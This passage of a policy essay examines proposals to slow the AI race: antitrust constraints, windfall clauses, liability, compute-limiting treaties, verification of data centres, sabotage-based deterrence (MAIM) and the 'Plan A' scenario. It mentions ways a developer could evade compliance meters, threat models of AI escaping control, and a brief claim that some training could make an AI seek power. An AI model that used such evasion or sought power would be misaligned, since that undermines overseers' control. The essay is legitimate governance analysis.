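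The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since companies can act alike without one. The public record suggests that the companies acted separately. OpenAI and Anthropic paused different work at different times, and Google released four models in about a month. The July statement was a request for government support, and competitors have long had the right to lobby together for a law. Even so, the suit could discourage a real agreement, because plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

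### What antitrust law already allows

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman was less concerned. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start building confidence in its safety.

Officials from both parties were sceptical, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, a former chair, said existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. His predecessor Jonathan Kanter argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no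 exemption because it is already legal.

Companies can already share information about software flaws, signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the government said that properly designed exchanges of this kind were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies can also test models together and report incidents to one another, provided they do not use those contacts to fix prices or release dates. Companies unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. A court may find the letter persuasive, but customers and state governments can still sue.

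The officials are probably right that companies don't need an exemption to warn one another about dangerous models. But that does not make it legal for them to agree to slow down, and Amodei's second step depends partly on such an agreement. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption, and several wanted official guidance instead. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for rules that limit competition.

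Companies could still pace themselves without an agreement if each watched its rivals and responded to them, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. When companies keep prices high in this way, economists call it tacit collusion, and American law generally tolerates it if the companies have no agreement. But companies that exchanged training plans and release dates to make pacing easier would face much more legal risk. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid this problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than coordinating with one another.

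### Giving away the prize

Under a windfall clause, companies would promise in advance to give a large share of any extraordinary AI profits to good causes. This would reduce what a company gains by winning the race, without directly limiting how fast it develops AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong's model, in which teams trade safety for speed.

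Suppose two firms must decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead, and each values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If µ is 2 and the firms later learn each other's capabilities, the published formulas give a 23 per cent chance of disaster without a clause and an expected value of 0.58 for each firm. If both pledge the entire prize, neither gains by beating the other, so both take every precaution. Each firm's payoff is then the value it places on the donations, so it should sign if that value is more than 0.58.

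More dangerous races make the clause more attractive. With five firms, the chance of disaster without a clause rises to 45 per cent and each firm's expected payoff is only 0.33. A firm should then sign even if it values the donations at 0.4 and would rather see a rival keep the money.

Firms can also sign after they know who is ahead. For example, if a leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5 and values the donations at 0.6, a pledge of 62.5 per cent of the prize would be enough to make complete safety its best choice, and would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. But a leader so far ahead that it already takes every precaution would gain nothing by signing.

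The winner might break the promise, particularly if its AI made it powerful enough to ignore the courts. Bova and colleagues reply that firms benefit enough from the clause to have a strong reason to find a way to make it binding. They also find that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause during the race. But a firm might still abandon it after winning, when it no longer needs the others to be careful. The clause also offers little to a government that wants military power, which cannot be donated as profits can.

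### Helping a rival to finish

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The pledge would reduce the number of rivals when the race was most dangerous.

In Armstrong's model, the leader could choose a much higher safety level if its closest rival dropped out. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and everyone knows everyone's capabilities. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of the second team and 0.4 ahead of the third chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the second team drops out, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8.

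However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough, and it has strong commercial reasons to say no. Outside evaluators could make that judgment more credible. An agreement to stop competing would also raise the same antitrust questions as a joint slowdown, unless the government approved it.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes to others, which changes the payoffs where the prospect of a shared disaster may not. In Tan's model, the expected loss from disaster doesn't affect the decision to deploy because it falls equally on the leader and the follower, whereas liability falls only on the leader. In the earlier example, where AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and costs 1 to deploy, the leader deploys if the prize is worth more than 1.25. If the leader also had to pay 5 for an unsafe deployment, the prize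 would have to be worth more than 2.5.

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* argued in 2025 that existing law makes AI companies liable and that new liability laws were unnecessary. Amodei wants to keep that liability, under which a company pays if it fails to take reasonable care, and add regulation. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

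Liability is a limited deterrent because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company expects to pay at most $10 billion. If people lost control of AI altogether, there might be no court to order payment. Liability is more useful against smaller accidents, such as a break-in at another company, and some of the precautions that prevent those may also prevent worse ones. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but, for similar reasons, insufficient.

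### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in the 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as secure software, vaccines and better ventilation against airborne diseases. A company or government can start this work without anyone else's agreement, and it keeps some of the benefit even if its rivals continue to race.

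AI could do much of the work of defending against careless or malicious AI systems, and Amodei expects well-designed systems to be among the best tools for it. But a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so defenders have to repair the flaws before attackers exploit them.

Better defences could also make racing more attractive. In the LessWrong model, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause can hold once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent. If defences make disaster only four times as bad, the chance has to exceed 20 per cent. At a 15 per cent chance, the expected loss from disaster for two countries that were racing anyway would fall from 1.35 to 0.6 times the value of winning, but two countries that had been pausing would each now have a reason to break the pause.

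Defence would work better alongside restraint than in place of it, and Buterin does not rely on defence alone. In a 2025 follow-up he also favoured liability and suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90 per cent for a year or two if stronger measures proved necessary. Limits on computing power can backfire when they only make rivals use their resources more efficiently, but a cut that large would be closer to a pause, and several governments would have to cooperate on it.

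## Proposed remedies: agreements and deterrence between states

A worldwide cut in computing power would require at least the American and Chinese governments to agree to it and check each other's compliance. They would have physical hardware to check, because the most capable AI models need thousands of specialised chips. Only a few factories can make these chips, and they sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city.

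### A treaty that limits training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty on this basis. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to halt work on superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and hold the first seats on its governing council. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

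- **More than 10²⁴ operations:** banned
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed with approval and monitoring
- **Fewer than 10²²:** unrestricted

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The proposed agreement would prohibit new training runs of that size but let people keep using existing models.

Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 would take four years to reach the banned amount of computation, but a hidden site with 10,000 would take a little over two days. The treaty can therefore allow small groups of chips, as long as nobody links many of them together, but inspectors must find the large groups.

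Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory onward. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

### What inspectors could see

Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to find it easy to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That is doubtful, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to serve customers. Inspectors would have to know what a data centre was being used for as well as where it was.

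In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described four ways to check for breaches of an agreement. Meters could record a site's power use, since training tends to draw more power than running a finished model and draws it in large, coordinated peaks. Chips could securely report what code they were running. Inspectors could re-run a random sample of a site's computations. Or a trusted AI system could read confidential records, report only whether it had found a breach, and then erase its memory.

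A developer might evade the meters by making training look like ordinary customer traffic. Random sampling is harder to evade. If inspectors re-run a random 1 per cent of a site's work and a forbidden training run consists of 300 separate jobs, they have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one of those jobs. But they can sample only work done on chips they know about.

Governments may also refuse inspections because they fear that human inspectors will remember what they see. Software can do the checking without keeping any of the information. Lawfare describes a demonstration of this approach by the nonprofit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the checking code themselves.

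*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort has hardly begun, and IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on verification technology. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes one design for equipment that existing data centres could install. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out its mistakes.

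Until better verification tools exist, governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections or on shutting data centres down, so an agreement to pace AI could turn into a pause. IFP suspects that even with better tools, nobody could verify a rule that allowed reinforcement learning only when it made a model safer, because compliance would depend on the developer's purpose.

### Why the limit would have to keep falling

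A fixed limit on operations would not stop AI from becoming more capable, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. IFP thinks it may be falling at least tenfold. To hold capability steady, the ban would have to fall just as fast:

| Years after signing | Limit if efficiency triples each year | Limit if it rises tenfold each year |
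|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10²¹ |

The allowance of 16 chips would have to shrink to one after about two and a half years at the slower rate, or 14 months at the faster one, and inspectors would then be looking for ordinary computers.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to watch through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. But a single discovery can greatly reduce the computing needed. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. The number of skilled people also matters less as AI does more of the research.

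The treaty requires little trust between governments, but it does require reliable detection and enough shared fear of disaster for them to let inspectors in. Hidden chips, a large gain in efficiency, or countries that stay outside could defeat it. Scher and colleagues expect that a pact between the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. A member could also leave openly and, because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, start a large training run almost at once.

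### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that governments will not keep a treaty without the threat of force, because their armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. They expect that if one state comes close to building an AI that could dominate the others or escape control, its rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished, and that a state that foresees this will have less reason to try.

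Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas a state practising MAIM would act first.

A rival state could first spy on the project, then secretly use hackers or insiders to corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the site's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also advise building large data centres far from cities.

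#### What rivals must be able to see

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI paper, says such deterrence requires a clear limit that rivals can monitor, and rivals who are able and willing to act when somebody crosses it. Security must keep dangerous models from terrorists while still allowing a rival government to spy on the project and disrupt it. IFP, by contrast, wants American companies to protect their models even from foreign governments, which could make sabotage harder.

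*Superintelligence Strategy* places the limit at fully automated AI research, which it describes as the most likely route to both dominance and loss of control. A government would have to learn that people no longer took part in a rival's research, which already relied heavily on AI, to notice that the rival had crossed this limit.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that detecting when a rival has crossed the limit is harder than the proposal suggests. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of having crossed it in a given year, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of the others. About two in three alarms would then be false, and a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a project that had not crossed the limit.

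Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor intelligence about rivals makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least encourages states to let each other inspect their AI projects. This is a fair reply to critics who would let the race continue, but it is weaker against those who prefer a treaty, because false alarms do more harm when governments have prepared to act on them, as they would under MAIM.

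#### Whether the threat would deter

Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues object that a state is about as badly off if its project is sabotaged as if it gives the project up, so it may as well try. In an example with invented numbers, dominance is worth 100, the project costs 10 and rivals have an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. The expected value of trying is then 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If the rivals also punished a failed attempt with sanctions that cost the state 20, the expected value would fall to 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6. Deterrence therefore needs either almost certain sabotage or a further penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja point to such penalties, including the expense of protecting the project and the risk that rivals will escalate.

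David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. Wildeford also criticizes the deterrence proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a few months into an overwhelming advantage.

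The greatest danger is that sabotage leads to war. Katzke and Futerman note that a government might choose a cyberattack or a conventional strike because it expected the victim not to respond with nuclear weapons. That expectation could be wrong. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

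Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that it may make the AI itself more dangerous. States would want systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed their rivals, and training for those traits could encourage an AI to seek power.

Fear of a rival's victory is enough to sustain deterrence, even without trust or a shared fear of losing control. But deterrence depends almost entirely on detection. It fails if a state can hide or protect its project, or if a rival mistakes ordinary research for a bid for dominance. It may also be temporary, since a project that needs fewer chips each year is harder to find. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a step towards inspections, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to show that its data centres are harmless. MIRI's treaty would also let its members use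 force to disrupt a project if diplomacy and sanctions had failed to stop it.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager's bargain, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would reward the laggard instead of threatening it. The leader would share some of its discoveries in return for the laggard's promise to stay out of the most dangerous research. Neither side would waste money on discoveries the other had already made, and the laggard would avoid repeating the leader's mistakes.

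A calculation much simpler than their model shows when both would accept. Suppose that winning is worth 10 and the laggard would win a race with probability *w*. A race costs each side 0.5 in expected losses from disaster, and staying out saves the laggard another 0.5 in research. The shared technology is worth 3 to the laggard, and sharing it costs the leader 1.5. The conditions are:

- **The laggard accepts:** 3 ≥ 10*w* − 1, so *w* is at most 40 per cent.
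- **The leader accepts:** 10 − 1.5 ≥ 10(1 − *w*) − 0.5, so *w* is at least 10 per cent.

If the laggard's chance of winning is below 10 per cent, the leader would rather race than share. If it is above 40 per cent, the laggard would rather race than accept the leader's offer. In Stafford and Trager's own model, a leader can also persuade a laggard that is far behind to stay out of the race if minor AI advances bring little benefit by themselves. Minor advances now earn companies billions, so that case is less relevant.

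The leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular advances on a schedule. Stafford and Trager think it would struggle to hide much, because it could not sell a product based on a secret discovery without revealing that the discovery existed. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and so profit from a discovery without selling anything.

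Choosing what to share would be difficult too. Some critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty think help with nuclear power also spread the knowledge needed for weapons. The problem is worse with AI, because a better way to train a model for medicine may also work for a model that breaks into computers.

The threat to resume the race lets the bargain work with little trust and imperfect detection. The bargain fails if the leader believes the laggard has no real chance, which is roughly the reason President Trump gave for not sharing AI with China.

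### Keeping a lead in order to slow down

The United States could instead try to get far enough ahead to slow down without China's consent. IFP estimates that export controls on chips have given the United States about ten times China's AI computing power and a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls could add several months. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add another seven months, according to an industry estimate. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case.

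If the United States then developed AI at half China's speed, an eight-month lead would last 16 months and a two-year lead would last four years. Either lead might last longer, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. It would end sooner if China stole an advanced model.

Current export controls on chips leave large gaps. The United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but Chinese companies also buy some American chips legally, smuggle others and rent more in foreign data centres. According to the White House, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

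Anthropic, which competes with the companies these controls hold back, argued in 2026 that policymakers should tighten the controls now to give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to a belief that whoever first builds something like AGI wins, and says this belief has helped lock the two countries into a struggle over AI. Beijing cannot tell whether the controls are meant to buy time for safety or to win.

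This approach requires no inspectors, but it requires more trust than it seems to. China would have to believe that the United States wanted a lead so that it could slow down, and nothing would oblige a future president to slow down. If China were not convinced, it could race harder, like the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model, which keeps racing after the leader has paused.

Export controls can also undermine the other remedies. If they cut the laggard's chance of winning from 20 to 5 per cent in the earlier example, the leader would no longer have a reason to share technology. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and chips smuggled past them would be the hardest for treaty inspectors to trace. IFP replies that a lead gives the United States more leverage in negotiations, and recommends talks with China on common safety guidelines. China agreed to a hotline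 for AI incidents while the controls were in force, but the hotline required neither country to give anything up.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), subtitled "Plan A", presents a scenario that combines a treaty with shared technology. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers think people can only delay superintelligence until the world is ready, not prevent it.

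Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace 98.5 per cent of existing ones. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side can audit the other. Companies still train and sell AI, but only up to a ceiling that the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at AI as capable as the best human experts, keep it in heavily guarded data centres and use it to work out how to align smarter AI.

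Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that its four principles are to buy time, publish all AI research, let other companies and countries catch up, and make the agreement reversible. If the agreement broke down after several years, rivals would resume the race with far more computing power, so they would agree in advance to destroy any data centres built since the signing. Destroying them would help with the problem that a country can leave a treaty and start training at once. But governments would have to destroy some of their most valuable property just when they had stopped trusting each other.

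In the scenario, China accepts the plan because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States would have to give up its lead, so the plan requires American leaders to fear disaster more than they value winning, and the scenario simply assumes that they do.

Verification would be cheap by comparison. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre.

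The 1.5 per cent of chips that nobody finds are a more serious concern. If efficiency tripled every year, they could match the current capacity of all the world's chips in under four years. At a tenfold rate, it would take less than two. Alexander reports that the team estimates a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the public projects would be advancing as well. But the plan's openness would give the hidden project everyone else's research. A pause at a fixed level would be riskier still, since the hidden project could keep advancing. Alexander therefore warns against pausing for too long.

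Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, compared with the 75 per cent that the AI Futures Project gives for a race at full speed. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because slower American progress would slow China too. A reader commenting on the project's announcement argues that a government frightened enough to sign such an agreement might take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

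### The case against any global agreement

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argued that if the United States stopped alone, it would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". An agreement that China kept would prevent the last of these effects, but not the first two.

China might not keep an agreement with the United States. American reporters and whistleblowers would probably expose an American violation sooner than anyone exposed a Chinese one, so the same inspections would constrain the United States more. Hidden cheating matters less if both governments fear disaster enough to hold back anyway, as they would in a stag hunt, but inspectors cannot measure that fear.

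An agreement would also give governments a lot of power. They would control the chips, approve training runs and keep track of researchers, and in MIRI's draft two countries would initially control the governing council. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse this power, but reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence with almost nothing to restrain them. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and somebody would succeed in controlling it. If it is decades away, the treaty would give governments these powers now to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

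The greatest harm from a halt could be the delay to AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose each year of delay led to 20 million deaths, about a third of the world's annual deaths. With roughly 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save lives on average only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. A 30-year halt would have to lower it by more than 7.5 points, which is most of the 10 per cent risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

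This calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests favour caution, and the medical advances that narrower AI could still bring during a halt. But it makes a short delay much easier to justify than one lasting decades, unless the danger is well above 10 per cent or takes decades to remove.
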